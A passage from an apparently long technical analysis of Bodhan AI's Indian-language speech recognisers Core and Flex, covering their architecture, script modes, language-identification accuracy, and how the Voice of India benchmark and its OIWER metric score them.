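| Vocabulary | 16,384 | 7,152 |
| Encoder parameters | about 811 million (estimate) | 811 million |
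| Decoder parameters | about 167 million (estimate) | 419 million |
| Total parameters | 978 million | 1.23 billion |

The two estimates for Canary assume that its encoder is the same size as Bodhan AI's, and a hand calculation supports this. In a decoder layer, self-attention and cross-attention each have four grids of 1,024 by 1,024 weights. The feed-forward network has two grids of 1,024 by 4,096, according to Hugging Face. That makes 16.8 million weights per layer, or 134 million for Canary's eight layers. The decoder also has a table with a vector for each token. Counting this table twice, once for reading tokens and once for scoring them, brings the total to 168 million.

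The same method gives 418 million parameters for a decoder with 24 layers and 7,152 tokens, almost exactly the published figure. Bodhan AI therefore appears to have kept Canary's layer design and added more layers.

Sankrityayan reports that the decoder is newly trained but doesn't explain why. Part of the reason is fairly clear. Canary's decoder had learned to spell European languages with a European vocabulary, and most of that is useless for writing Odia. The encoder's knowledge transfers better because an *m* or a pause sounds much the same in any language, so it makes sense to keep the encoder and replace the decoder.

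The decoder's extra depth is harder to explain. A decoder for 27 languages has to learn the spelling and grammar of each, and how speakers mix them with English. Flex's decoder also has to learn up to three ways of writing the same sentence. More layers give it more capacity for this, and 1.3 million hours of audio is enough to train them. NVIDIA's Canary Riva 1B also has 24 layers in its decoder, and the same number in its encoder. Bodhan AI has not published a comparison with a shallower decoder, so it is unknown how much the additional 16 layers improve accuracy.

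The decoder's layers add time because they have to run for every token. Rekesh and colleagues compared two decoders by translating English speech into German with the same FastConformer encoder. A Transformer decoder with only six layers took 161 seconds, while a lighter type called an RNN-Transducer took 45. The Transformer's translations were better, scoring 31.4 against 27.9 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

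### A mismatch in the file size

Bodhan AI gives the size of both models as 4.6 GB. It describes Core's weights as "fp32 on disk", which means that each parameter takes up 32 bits, or four bytes, so Core's 1.23 billion parameters need 4.92 billion bytes. That matches the stated size if a gigabyte is 2³⁰ bytes (strictly a gibibyte, or GiB), as many programs count it, rather than a billion.

Flex's listed file size and precision do not match. Bodhan AI lists the precision as fp16, or two bytes per parameter, which would make a file of 2.3 GiB. The developer of the Apple version describes the original Flex file as fp32, and the version converted to fp16 takes up 2.29 GB, about the size expected. The listed file size is therefore probably right and the listed precision wrong. "fp16" may refer to how Bodhan AI runs the model, since software can load 32-bit weights and round them to 16 bits to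 save memory. Core's documentation distinguishes the precision of the stored weights from the precision used to run the model, which it gives as bf16, another 16-bit format.

### The 30-second window

Someone has to split long recordings, such as lessons, into short clips before the model transcribes them. Sankrityayan notes that the hosted service accepts at most 30 seconds of audio per request. The downloadable version doesn't enforce a limit, but it doesn't split long recordings either. The developer of the Apple conversion warns that accuracy falls sharply beyond about 45 seconds, and says the longest clip used in training was 30 seconds.

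The limit therefore comes from the training, not the type of encoder. Rekesh and colleagues processed 25 minutes of audio at once with a FastConformer on a single graphics processor. They reached 675 minutes, more than 11 hours, by restricting each vector's attention to about 10 seconds on either side. To keep the model accurate, they trained it further with the restriction in place. Bodhan AI reports no such training for Core and Flex, and their decoders have never tracked a position among more than 376 vectors.

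Cutting a recording every 30 seconds will split some words. NVIDIA's software for Canary handles this by overlapping neighbouring chunks by one second and then merging the text. With this method, an hour-long lesson would need about 125 chunks. Another option is to cut during pauses, which are harder to find in a recording from a noisy market than in a lecture.

Neither method carries context from one 30-second chunk to the next, so the decoder may spell an unusual name inconsistently across chunks. If the user doesn't specify the language, the model identifies it separately for each chunk, so the language it chooses may also vary.

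### Canary or Nemotron?

Press reports name a different base model. Deccan Chronicle's *IIT Madras' CoE Rolls Out Four AI Models for Indian Languages* (2026) reported on 5 September that Bodhan AI had "post-trained NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 ASR" (trained the finished model further) to support Indian languages, dialects and accents. Free Press Journal repeated this a week later, citing a press release. Neither report mentions Canary, and Bodhan AI's documentation for Core and Flex does not mention Nemotron.

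NVIDIA's *nemotron 3.5 asr streaming 0.6b* (2026) describes a recogniser with 600 million parameters, released in June 2026 for transcribing live speech. It has a FastConformer encoder, like Canary, but its decoder is an RNN-Transducer, which moves through the encoder's vectors in order and writes tokens as it goes, so it can start before the speaker has finished. Judging by the published specifications, Core and Flex are not versions of Nemotron 3.5 ASR, because they are twice as large and have Transformer decoders.

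The press reports may refer to a third model. In an earlier version of Flex's documentation, Bodhan AI compared Flex with a streaming version for live speech, which it called both "realtime" and "lite". Nemotron would be the natural base for such a model, but Bodhan AI does not confirm this, and Sankrityayan lists real-time streaming as future work. Alternatively, the writers of the press release may simply have used the name of NVIDIA's newer product line.

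NVIDIA's own material does not resolve the question. NVIDIA's *what open speech models handle hindi english or mandarin english code switching* treats Nemotron and Canary as separate products, recommending Nemotron for live audio and Canary for recorded calls. It also lists Hindi and Mandarin among Canary's 25 languages, but NVIDIA's documentation for Canary-1b-v2 lists only European ones.

The choice of base model affects how much of Core and Flex's ability comes from Bodhan AI's own training. Nemotron 3.5 ASR already supported Hindi. Canary-1b-v2 supported English but no Indian languages, so if it is the base, almost everything Core and Flex can do in Indian languages comes from Bodhan AI's training. Bodhan AI's documentation is the better evidence, because it is specific and the layer counts fit. Anyone who has downloaded the weights could check by comparing Flex's encoder with Canary's,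 since a model's weights usually stay recognisably close to their original values after further training.

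## How the models choose a language and a script

Flex's prompt sets the language of the speech and the form of the text. The user chooses the form and can either state the language or let the model identify it. Automatic identification works well for Tamil but very badly for Hindi and its close relatives.

### Three forms of one sentence

Bodhan AI's Hindi example, "I uploaded three files at five o'clock yesterday", ends with the words for "three files uploaded". Each mode writes that ending differently:

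| Mode | "Three files uploaded" | What Bodhan AI recommends it for |
|---|---|---|
| Native script | तीन फाइल्स अपलोड कीं | Production use |
| Mixed script | 3 files upload कीं | Formatted text with digits |
| Romanized | 3 files upload kin | Search indexes, keyword spotting and screens that show only Latin letters |

Mixed mode writes English words in Latin letters and turns number words into digits. No mode writes English words in Latin letters without also converting the numbers. The romanized example has digits, so romanized output can presumably contain number mistakes too, although Bodhan AI warns about them only for mixed mode.

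The developer of a second unofficial conversion of Bodhan AI's Flex, made to run on Apple computers, chose mixed mode for an app called Muesli. On 30 seconds of synthetic office Hinglish, the converted model produced exactly the same transcript as the original, including the mistakes.

Core offers only native script, so users who want digits or Latin letters have to add them with other software. Bodhan AI doesn't explain the restriction, but it recommends Core for accuracy and Flex for its wider choice of modes and languages. The restriction probably exists so that Core's decoder has only one way of writing each sentence to learn.

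Kashmiri, Sindhi and Manipuri are each written in two scripts. Bodhan AI gives one code for each language and no setting for choosing the script, so users have to run a sample to see which one the model outputs.

### Ambiguous numbers

Inverse text normalization (ITN) turns spoken forms into written ones, such as "five" into "5". Bodhan AI calls it "genuinely ambiguous in places" and expects mixed mode to sometimes get it wrong.

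Different written forms can sound the same, so converting speech to writing can require a choice even when the reverse is easy. *NeMo Inverse Text Normalization* (2021), on NVIDIA's tool for this task, gives the example of "one thousand", which can be written "1000" or "1,000". Likewise, "three pm" can be "3pm" or "3:00pm".

Hindi adds its own ambiguities. The word दो means both "two" and "give", so फाइल दो can be "file two" or "give me the file". Similarly, एक means both "one" and "a", and a transcript that turned every एक into "1" would be tiresome to read.

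*How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (Josh Talks, 2026), a test of another company's recogniser, gives a more serious example from a Punjabi clip. The speaker, discussing prices, says "four hundred, five hundred", then "seven eight hundred". Speakers of many Indian languages put two numbers side by side to give a rough range, here 700 to 800. Software that converts each number separately could write "7 800", which looks like a price about ten times as high.

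Better rules would not solve all of this. *THA* (2026), which describes an ITN tool for Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, gives the example of a telephone number read out in chunks, where the words alone don't show how to group the digits. Other choices are matters of style, such as whether to write small numbers as digits and whether to use Latin digits or the script's own. Flex writes "3" in its Hindi example, although Devanagari has the digit ३.

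Flex's decoder has an advantage over text-only tools because it has access to the audio, including any pause between "seven" and "eight hundred". But once it writes "7 800", readers of the transcript can't tell which words the speaker used.

### No standard romanization

Bodhan AI notes that most Indian languages have no single accepted spelling in Latin letters. Flex follows the convention it learned in training, which may differ from the one a customer already uses.

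Benton, Gutkin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification*, show how much spelling varies when South Asian languages are written in Latin script. They used lists of 265,000 words in 11 of these languages, for which people had supplied an average of 2.8 Latin spellings per word. If each word in a ten-word sentence had that many, there would be about 30,000 ways to spell the sentence. When they had five transliteration models romanize the same Hindi sentence, they got five different versions, with four spellings of the word for "last": *pichhale*, *pichale*, *pichle* and *pichhle*.

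This complicates search, one of the uses that Bodhan AI suggests for romanized output. People will type the same word with different spellings, though Flex may well spell it consistently, so a search system needs to accept several spellings or convert queries to Flex's convention first.

Romanization also discards information. The last word of the example, *kin*, could stand for कीं ("did") or किन ("which"), so software that converts the text back to Devanagari has to guess from context. Romanization also makes the language harder to identify. Benton and colleagues report that the best systems in an earlier test identified the language with nearly 99% accuracy for native-script text, but only a little over 80% for romanized text. Romanized Hindi and Urdu are especially hard to tell apart. Romanized transcripts are therefore best stored with their language code.

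### English words in Indian scripts

Using native script avoids romanization but creates a similar problem for English words. These words are common in everyday speech but lack fully standardized spellings in Indian scripts, according to *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (2026). In one Hindi clip, Josh Talks accepts यूज़, यूज and "use" for the same English word. In one of its Assamese clips, the human transcript spells a loanword (roughly "hotcase") two ways within a few seconds. A test that accepts only one spelling counts the others as errors.

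Some English words also become identical when written in Devanagari. "Wait" and "weight" are both वेट, so a clinic that searches its Hindi transcripts for patients' weights will also find uses of "wait". Mixed mode can avoid this because the decoder can use context to choose between the standard English spellings.

### Why Bodhan AI recommends native script

Bodhan AI recommends native-script mode for production, with customers applying their own ITN afterwards if needed. The main advantage is that this mode keeps numbers as words. If a bank finds that its ITN software turns "seven eight hundred" into "7 800", it can correct the rule and reprocess its old transcripts without transcribing the audio again.

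*indic-punct* (2022) describes an open tool for this step in Indian languages. The tool finds the number words, labels them, and builds the written form from the labels. It starts with a short list of basic numbers and uses rules to combine them into larger ones. Such rules run quickly. The Khmer tool in *THA* took a median of 8.6 milliseconds per sentence on one laptop processor core.

The recommendation is less convincing for English words. A number converter won't turn अपलोड back into "upload". Transliteration software could, but it may write "weight" for "wait". A service that needs both native and mixed transcripts could run Flex twice on each recording, keeping the native one as the record and displaying the mixed one.

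### How the model identifies a language

Language identification means deciding from the audio which language someone is speaking. If the user doesn't specify a language, the encoder processes the recording and the decoder takes one extra step to score the possible languages. The software then puts the highest-scoring language in the prompt, and the decoder writes the transcript from the same encoder output. *Anuvani-LID* (Fernandes and Choudhary, 2026) describes a similar method in OpenAI's Whisper, whose decoder produces a language token before it transcribes.

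The result is a list of languages ranked by score. In Bodhan AI's example, Tamil scores 0.9812, Malayalam 0.0104 and Kannada 0.0031. Users can also request the list without the transcript.

If the user supplies a language, it always overrides the model's choice. The software can still return the model's ranking, so a developer can see when the top-ranked language differs from the one the user supplied.

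Users can also restrict the list of candidates, for example to the languages that a helpline supports. Bodhan AI warns that the software then silently assigns audio in an excluded language to the nearest permitted one. In the Tamil example, if Tamil were excluded, the software would choose Malayalam, although its original score was about 1%. If the software also rescales the remaining scores to add up to 100%, which Bodhan AI doesn't specify, Malayalam's score would rise to 55% and look like a reasonable guess. Even without a restriction, the software assigns speech in a language that the model doesn't cover, such as Tulu or Gondi, to one that it does.

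The scores are useful as a warning only if they match how often the model is right, a property called calibration. Fernandes and Choudhary measured it for Anuvani-LID, their language identifier. After a simple adjustment, its confidence differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Bodhan AI gives no such figure for either model, so a score of 0.98 may not mean a 98% chance of being right.

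### Which languages Flex gets right

Bodhan AI gives identification accuracies for eight of Flex's 27 languages:

| Language | Accuracy | Misidentified per 100 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Malayalam | 0.98 | 2 |
| Tamil | 0.98 | 2 |
| Kannada | 0.96 | 4 |
| Bengali | 0.96 | 4 |
| Urdu | 0.49 | 51 |
| Maithili | 0.36 | 64 |
| Hindi | 0.26 | 74 |
| Bhojpuri | 0.05 | 95 |

Choosing at random among 27 languages would be right 3.7% of the time, so the result for Bhojpuri is barely better than chance. Bodhan AI does not say which recordings it used or how long they were. Length makes a large difference. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Fernandes and Choudhary's identifier scored 0.96 on full recordings of read speech but 0.76 when the recordings were cut to one second.

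The strangest result is that Flex fails to identify Hindi about three times out of four. Bodhan AI's documentation for Core warns of the opposite problem, that Core too often labels Bhojpuri, Maithili and Urdu as Hindi. The two models may behave differently, or Flex may mistake some Hindi recordings for Haryanvi or Chhattisgarhi, two close relatives of Hindi that Core lacks. A table of which languages Flex confuses with which would settle this, but Bodhan AI says only that Flex mistakes each of the four weak languages for a "close neighbour".

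### Why related languages are hard to tell apart

Hindi and Urdu use different scripts, but that doesn't help identify the language of a recording. *A Comparative Study of Pre-trained Speech Encoders and Training Objectives* (Basu, J and colleagues, 2026) describes the spoken forms as nearly identical, with the same set of sounds and differences mainly in formal vocabulary. An everyday question, such as the price of onions, may not contain any word that distinguishes the two.

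Researchers trained language identifiers for 42 languages. One used a FastConformer encoder, the same type as Flex's but trained separately. It averaged 84.3% on Dravidian languages, the family of Tamil, Malayalam and Kannada, but only 47.5% on the group that includes Hindi, Urdu, Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi. It labelled almost all the Urdu as Hindi. A shortage of data in particular languages can't explain the gap, since each language had the same amount of training speech.

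The labels are partly a matter of convention. Fernandes and Choudhary note that India's 2011 census grouped 56 mother tongues under Hindi, including Bhojpuri with 50.6 million speakers. If the people or programs that labelled Flex's training audio did the same, the model will have learned to label some Bhojpuri as Hindi. This would be easy to miss in weakly labelled data, because nobody listens to most of the recordings.

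Choosing a single label is even harder when speakers mix languages. When Fernandes and Choudhary tested Anuvani-LID on Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English, it labelled 28% of the recordings Urdu and 23% English. The English label is partly right, but the main language should have been Hindi.

Still, similarity doesn't fully explain Flex's results. On ordinary recordings of speakers who were not in its training data, Anuvani-LID labelled only 4.7% of the Hindi as Maithili and 4.0% of the Urdu as Hindi. It has about a tenth as many parameters as Flex, but it only identifies languages. It doesn't cover Bhojpuri, but Basu and colleagues report moderate accuracy on it for both their identifiers. The tests used different recordings, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but Flex's accuracy of 5% probably reflects how Bodhan AI trained it more than any limit in the audio.

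### What happens to 100 Bhojpuri recordings

If a service sends 100 Bhojpuri recordings to Flex without a language label, at an accuracy of 0.05 the model will identify about five as Bhojpuri and the rest as other languages. A recording mistaken for Hindi or Maithili will still be transcribed in Devanagari, so the script won't reveal the error. The service is more likely to notice when a recording is mistaken for Urdu, because the transcript will be in Perso-Arabic script.

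The wrong language label can also change the words in a transcript. One of Josh Talks' Bhojpuri clips contains कहल जाला ("is called"), which in Hindi would be कहा जाता है. A decoder with a Hindi prompt may keep the Bhojpuri phrase or replace it with the Hindi one. In another clip, a speaker mentions Maithili and the city of Darbhanga, but ElevenLabs' recogniser, Scribe v2, produced an unrelated Hindi sentence beginning "Yes, that's why I'm saying". *Maithili* sounds a little like the Hindi for "I, therefore", which may explain the error, though poor audio could also have caused it. Flex may do better.

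There is some evidence that a wrong label can be fairly harmless. Core has no language code for Chhattisgarhi, but its error rate on the language was 13.6%, the same as for Flex, which has one. Bodhan AI hasn't published transcription scores with and without the correct label, which would show how much the identification errors matter.

Errors caused by the wrong script may be easier to fix in Urdu. Josh Talks found that Scribe v2 wrote about 7% of Urdu clips in Devanagari, and that converting the letters to Perso-Arabic removed most of the resulting errors. The share of clips in the wrong script rose with clip length, from under 1% of those shorter than three seconds to almost 19% of those longer than 14 seconds.

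### When a service doesn't know the caller's language

The value of automatic identification depends on where the callers live. Suppose Bodhan AI's accuracies apply to helpline calls. If a helpline in southern India receives 100 calls each in Tamil, Malayalam and Kannada, Flex will correctly identify the language of 292 of the 300. If one in Bihar receives 100 calls each in Hindi, Urdu, Maithili and Bhojpuri, Flex will correctly identify only 116 of the 400, compared with the 100 that would be correct if every call were labelled Hindi.

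Bodhan AI advises users to specify the language whenever they know it. A service may already have it from an earlier call or a registration form. Comparing that label with the model's choice can reveal wrong labels in Tamil, but it is nearly useless in Hindi, where the check would wrongly flag about 74 of every 100 correctly labelled recordings.

Adding a dedicated language identifier such as Anuvani-LID would help with Hindi, Urdu and Maithili, but not Bhojpuri. The most reliable method is to have callers press a key for their language, then use that label for the whole call. The language on a registration form can be correct but differ from the one used on the call, because many Indians speak more than one language. Fernandes and Choudhary note that Maithili speakers from the eastern part of the region often switch to Hindi when talking to people from elsewhere. The menu should therefore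 ask which language callers want to use now, rather than which one they speak at home.

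## How accuracy is measured for Indian languages

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate (WER), which compares its output with a reference, a transcript that people have written or checked:

**WER = (S + D + I) / N**

S is the number of wrong words (substitutions), D is the number of missing words (deletions), I is the number of extra words (insertions), and N is the number of words in the reference. If the two texts can be aligned in several ways, the scoring software uses the alignment with the fewest errors.

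The formula works well when every spoken word has one correct written form, but Hindi words often have several. Bodhan AI's sentence about uploading three files has eight words in native script. If that version is the reference, the mixed-script version has a WER of 50% because it writes four of the eight words differently (5 for पांच, 3 for तीन, "files" for फाइल्स and "upload" for अपलोड), although all of them are correct. A recogniser that writes only in Devanagari can still get a WER of 12.5% by writing "files" as फ़ाइल्स, with a dot under the first letter that many writers leave out. Writing तीस ("thirty") for तीन ("three") also gives a WER of 12.5%, so a wrong number and an optional dot count equally.

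A number written in digits can count as two errors. Josh Talks gives the example of a six-word sentence containing पांच सौ, "five hundred". A recogniser that writes 500 is marked as substituting one word and deleting another, which gives a word error rate of 33%.

Some testers use character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words. This makes the penalty for the dot much smaller, but it doesn't help with "files" and फाइल्स, which share no characters. According to *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, it can also make a recogniser look better than it is, because one wrong character may force the user to retype a whole word on an Indian-language keyboard.

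### Two correct transcripts can differ by 20%

That paper, published in March 2026 by researchers at AI4Bharat and Sarvam AI, introduced the measure that Bodhan AI now uses. To estimate the size of the problem, the researchers first ran a version of Canary adapted to Indian languages on IndicVoices recordings in 22 languages and asked experienced transcribers to correct its output. This gave them two human-approved transcripts of each recording, the original and the corrected one, and the WER between the two averaged 20.4%. A recogniser that exactly matched one transcript could therefore be scored as getting about a fifth of the words wrong when compared with the other.

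Besides spelling, some of this comes from mistakes by the original transcribers and from recordings that are ambiguous without more context. Still, in most of these languages, a WER of 20% against a single transcript is a poor indication of how many words a recogniser misidentified.

One older solution is to have several people transcribe each recording, then score the model's output against the closest transcript. This is expensive, and a few transcripts can't cover every combination of spellings because many borrowed English words can be spelled five or more ways.

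### How OIWER works

Orthographically informed word error rate (OIWER) uses one transcript but gives each word a list of accepted forms. To make the lists, the researchers first asked language experts what kinds of variation to allow. They settled on seven:

- vowel signs and other marks, such as the dot in फ़ाइल्स
- spellings of borrowed words
- compound words written together or apart
- spellings that reflect an accent or dialect
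- consonants written joined or separately
- sandhi, in which neighbouring words merge and the sounds at the join change
- numbers, dates and units written as words or symbols

They then gave each transcript to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, with these categories and some examples, and asked it to list the alternatives. Gemini got the whole sentence because context can determine whether two words may merge. Finally, 61 native-speaking transcribers added missing forms and removed wrong ones. This took 1.2 minutes per recording, half the time needed to transcribe it from scratch. The finished lists averaged 1.3 to 3.2 forms per word, depending on the language.

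Suppose the lists for the example sentence accept पांच or 5; तीन or 3; फाइल्स, फ़ाइल्स or "files"; and अपलोड or "upload". The other four words have one form each. The scoring software finds the best match between these eight lists and the recogniser's output using dynamic programming, which solves smaller versions of a problem first and stores the answers in a table to solve the full problem.

Let E(i, j) be the smallest number of errors when matching the first i lists with the first j words of the output. If every accepted form is a single word, the rule for filling the table is:

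**E(i, j) = min { E(i−1, j−1) + c, E(i−1, j) + 1, E(i, j−1) + 1 }**

Here c is 0 if output word j is on list i, and 1 if it isn't. The first option is a match or a substitution, the second a deletion and the third an insertion. The software starts from E(0, 0) = 0 and works through the table until it has covered every list and word. Forms with more than one word, such as "five hundred" as an alternative to "500", add more routes through the table. If each list has only one form, the result is ordinary WER.

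In the mixed-script version, every word is on its list, so c is 0 at all eight steps and the score falls from 50% to 0%. Other versions of the sentence do less well:

| Recogniser's output | Difference from the reference | WER | OIWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native script with फ़ाइल्स | An optional dot | 12.5% | 0% |
| Mixed script | Two numbers and two English words | 50% | 0% |
| Romanized | All eight words | 100% | 50% |
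| Native script with तीस | "Thirty" instead of "three" | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The romanized version still scores 50% because these lists include Latin spellings of English words but not of Hindi ones. A fair test of romanized output would need different lists. The score for फाइलें, the other Hindi plural of "files", would depend on whether the editors had included it.

### The test against human judgement

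To test whether OIWER matches what people consider an error, the researchers went back to the corrected transcripts and counted the changes transcribers had made to Canary's output. They called the result the perceived error rate and compared it with plain WER, OIWER and WER-SN, an earlier method that standardizes spelling and word breaks before scoring.

WER-SN averaged 1.5 points lower than plain WER, and OIWER averaged 6.3 points lower. OIWER was 4.9 points closer to the perceived rate than WER-SN but still 6.9 points above it, so it closed roughly half of the gap between plain WER and the perceived rate. The remaining gap was only 1.5 points in Malayalam and was especially large in Telugu and Konkani. The OIWER paper attributes this remaining gap to ambiguous recordings.

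The perceived rate may be too low. People who correct a draft tend to leave anything that sounds plausible, including words they would have written differently if they had transcribed the audio from scratch. The comparison with WER-SN is also slightly uncertain, because the researchers had to replace its private pronunciation software with an open-source program.

OIWER also narrows the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the more accurate adapted Canary, from 18.1 points on plain WER to 11.5. In Tamil, the gap shrinks from 17.4 points to 4.3. Plain WER probably favours models that spell words the way the test's transcribers do, which has little to do with how well they recognise speech.

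### What is in Voice of India

*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir et al., 2026) describes the test that Bodhan AI uses for its main results. The test contains 536 hours of unscripted telephone speech, divided into about 306,000 utterances that average 6.3 seconds. The 36,691 speakers come from 139 regional clusters and speak 15 languages, which are 13 of the 22 scheduled languages plus Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi. The test therefore leaves out 12 of Flex's 27 languages, including English.

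The unscripted recordings are arranged conversations, not sentences read aloud or real customer calls. Josh Talks recruited people through its online community, checked that they knew the language, and paid them to talk in pairs about assigned topics such as travel, education or daily life. Each topic came with an opening question and follow-ups. Josh Talks recorded each speaker on a separate channel.

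Filtering left about 1,000 hours per language, from which the team chose 21 to 53 hours for the test. Each regional cluster's share of the test matches its share of the population in the 2011 census. Within those limits, the team preferred utterances with rare words. A word occurring no more than 100 times in the collection scored 50 points, and one occurring more than 1,000 times scored half a point. An utterance's score was the average of its words' scores. An utterance of four common words therefore scored 0.5, but replacing one with a rare word raised the score to 12.9.

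This makes the vocabulary harder than that of an ordinary phone call. The audio may be easier, because the team discarded the utterances with the worst sound quality. Josh Talks says that noisy recordings make up only 3–7% of the data for each language, and a call centre with bad lines could easily have more.

The number of speakers also ranges from 7,833 for Telugu to 320 for Kannada, so a Kannada score depends much more on how individual speakers talk than a Telugu score does.

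### How people checked the transcripts

A speech recogniser produced the first draft of each transcript. The team used its own versions of OpenAI's Whisper for 11 languages, and Indic Conformer, an earlier open model from AI4Bharat, for Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili. A native speaker then checked the draft against the audio. Bhogale and colleagues report six further rounds of checking by independent annotators.

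Josh Talks describes the process differently. Its account has six stages, but one is the machine draft and two are for the lists of accepted forms, so people check the transcript in three rounds. That is still more than most speech datasets get, though the two accounts should agree.

Another Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the lists. It received the correct transcript and every tested system's output, and suggested all the valid alternatives. The team then asked it to review its suggestions and remove any that changed the meaning. If at least four of the eight best systems agreed on something that wasn't on the list, the software flagged the passage, and people reviewed it if the meaning was very different. The team also made half-finished words and hesitations optional, so a recogniser can include or omit them without penalty.

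Once the lists are complete, scoring doesn't involve a language model, and the same output always gets the same score. Voice of India's official scoring program, *voi_oiwer*, is open source. It removes punctuation, standardizes how characters are encoded, and aligns the output with the lists, so OIWER doesn't measure whether commas and full stops are correct.

Bodhan AI reports identical numbers for Core and Flex, but calls them OIWER in the Core documentation and "Word Error Rate" in the Flex documentation. These numbers are not directly comparable with plain WER from another test.

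### The April 2026 results

Bhogale and colleagues tested 14 recognisers. They used 20% as a rough limit for practical usefulness, and every system exceeded it in at least one language. These are the results of four systems in six languages:

| System | Hindi | Urdu | Tamil | Malayalam | Bhojpuri | Maithili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0 | 7.0 | 14.2 | 18.9 | 20.9 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0 | 9.1 | 15.7 | 21.7 | 18.4 | 25.6 |
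| Indic Conformer | 8.2 | 8.1 | 19.9 | 26.0 | 35.4 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 33.9 | 35.4 | 64.2 | 97.0 | 49.0 | 60.4 |

Sarvam Audio, from Sarvam AI, performed best overall, but its error rate was above 20% in Bhojpuri and Maithili. Bhogale and colleagues say it had the lowest error rate in 13 of the 15 languages, but their table shows this for only 12, including one tie, because Indic Conformer's error rate was 0.1 points lower in Maithili.

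The worst single result was GPT-4o mini Transcribe's 295.9% in Gujarati, or almost three errors for every word spoken. Bhogale and colleagues attribute such scores to models inventing text and failing to identify the language.

Location mattered almost as much as language. Averaged over four systems, the error rate was about 4% in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, and 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala. For Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu, it was 55–65%. The test has only 349 Chhattisgarhi speakers in total, so the Tamil Nadu figure probably comes from very few people.

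Josh Talks also compared the results with those on FLEURS, a public test that uses recordings of people reading sentences aloud. In Tamil, GPT-4o Transcribe had an error rate of 18.6% on FLEURS and 64.2% on Voice of India, while Sarvam Audio's error rate was 14.2% on both. Josh Talks sees this as evidence that developers have tuned their models to FLEURS. Tuning may explain part of the gap, but telephone conversation is also much harder to transcribe than read speech, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

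### Can the lists hide real errors?

A list that accepts too many variants will count mistakes as correct. Josh Talks has published the lists for one Hindi sentence, about paints and sprays that damage the skin. The phrase यूज़ करते हैं ("use", with a plural subject) occurs twice in it. The list for the first occurrence accepts only the plural हैं, but the list for the second also accepts the singular है. People often leave out the mark that distinguishes the two, so it is reasonable either to accept both or to require हैं, but the lists should be the same for both occurrences.

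Voice of India also accepts some everyday forms in place of formal ones, such as वो for वे ("they"). This is sensible for a helpline, where the meaning is the same, but less suitable for an app for children's reading practice, which must identify the exact word the child said.

Letting Gemini 3 Flash see the systems' output helps it find spellings that recognisers use, but adds another risk because it also presents their mistakes as candidates. It is unclear how much people corrected the result. Bhogale and colleagues mention human review only for the flagged passages, but Josh Talks says native speakers approved, shortened or extended every list, and Khapra has described the variants as manually curated.

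There is decent evidence that lists of this kind aren't too generous overall. In the March experiment, OIWER was 6.9 points higher than the perceived error rate, so it was stricter than the human correctors. Gemini's unedited lists also gave scores close to those from the human-edited ones, with a coefficient of determination of 0.89 (1 would be perfect agreement). The Voice of India lists also exclude many of the forms that recognisers produce. Josh Talks' *How Well Does Microsoft Speech-to-Text Understand Indian Speech?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's recogniser wrote about 29% of English loanwords in a form that wasn't on any list, compared with 10–14% for six other systems.

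But the March experiment used different recordings, an earlier Gemini model and lists that people had edited throughout. Repeating the experiment on Voice of India would be the most direct way to answer the objection, but Bhogale and colleagues don't report doing so.

### AI4Bharat helped make both the test and the model

Khapra, the principal investigator at both organisations behind Indic-Transcribe, also co-wrote the OIWER and Voice of India papers. NCN Online's *Global speech AI struggles to understand India* presents Voice of India as the national standard for testing speech recognition. It would be better for a national standard to come from people who don't also build one of the competing models.

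The connection could unintentionally affect scores. The March experiment showed that people who correct a machine's draft keep its spelling wherever it is acceptable. Indic Conformer produced the drafts for Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili. In April, it did better than Gemini 3 Pro in those four languages and worse in the other 11.

This pattern is consistent with a bias towards the model that wrote the drafts, but it could also have arisen because the team chose Indic Conformer for languages it was already unusually good at. The lists of accepted forms should also remove most of the advantage from spelling, but not from ambiguous words that the checkers left unchanged.

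Any such bias would help Core only if it transcribes speech similarly to Indic Conformer, and only to that degree. This is plausible if AI4Bharat trained both on similar transcripts. The bias is unlikely to explain Core's whole lead, since Core is ahead of Sarvam's Saaras V3 in all 15 languages, including the 11 where Whisper produced the drafts. The lists may even put Core at a slight disadvantage, because Gemini made them with access to the April systems' output, so they could lack valid but unusual spellings from a newer model.

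Other facts also count against deliberate favouritism. AI4Bharat's own model was well behind Sarvam's in most of the April results, and the OIWER paper has a co-author from Sarvam AI. Josh Talks, a separate company, published the same scores for Core as Bodhan AI did. None of this replaces a test by people with no connection to either developer.

### Have developers heard the recordings?

Josh Talks keeps the main test set private to stop developers from training on it, and says that no model provider sees the audio or the lists. It offers developers a small public sample to practise on and runs the private test on request. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) similarly announced new private English recordings for its speech recognition leaderboard, although the leaderboard's default average still uses only public ones.

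The promise is hard to take literally because AI4Bharat is a model provider, and its researchers helped design the test and analyse the results. They may have kept the audio from the colleagues who trained Indic-Transcribe, but neither Bodhan AI nor Josh Talks describes such a separation. Testing a commercial service through its public interface also means sending it the recordings, which the provider could in principle keep. Josh Talks can avoid this with downloadable models like Core by running them on its own computers.

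A model could also do better on the test by training on other recordings from the same collection. The test's 536 hours are less than 4% of the roughly 15,000 hours that remained after filtering. The other recordings cover the same topics, were made the same way and probably include many of the same speakers. Bhogale and colleagues don't say who has trained on them.

Keeping the test private also prevents outsiders from checking the scores, and some scores have changed. In Hindi, Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.0% in April and 4.7% in Josh Talks' August report, while Bodhan AI gives it 9.3%. Indic Conformer's score in Maithili fell from 24.7% in April to 15.4% in August. Google can update Gemini at any time, but Indic Conformer is a downloadable model that stays the same unless AI4Bharat releases a new version, so the lists, transcripts or settings have probably changed. Josh Talks doesn't explain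 the differences, so scores from the same table are the safest to compare.

### Some errors matter more than others

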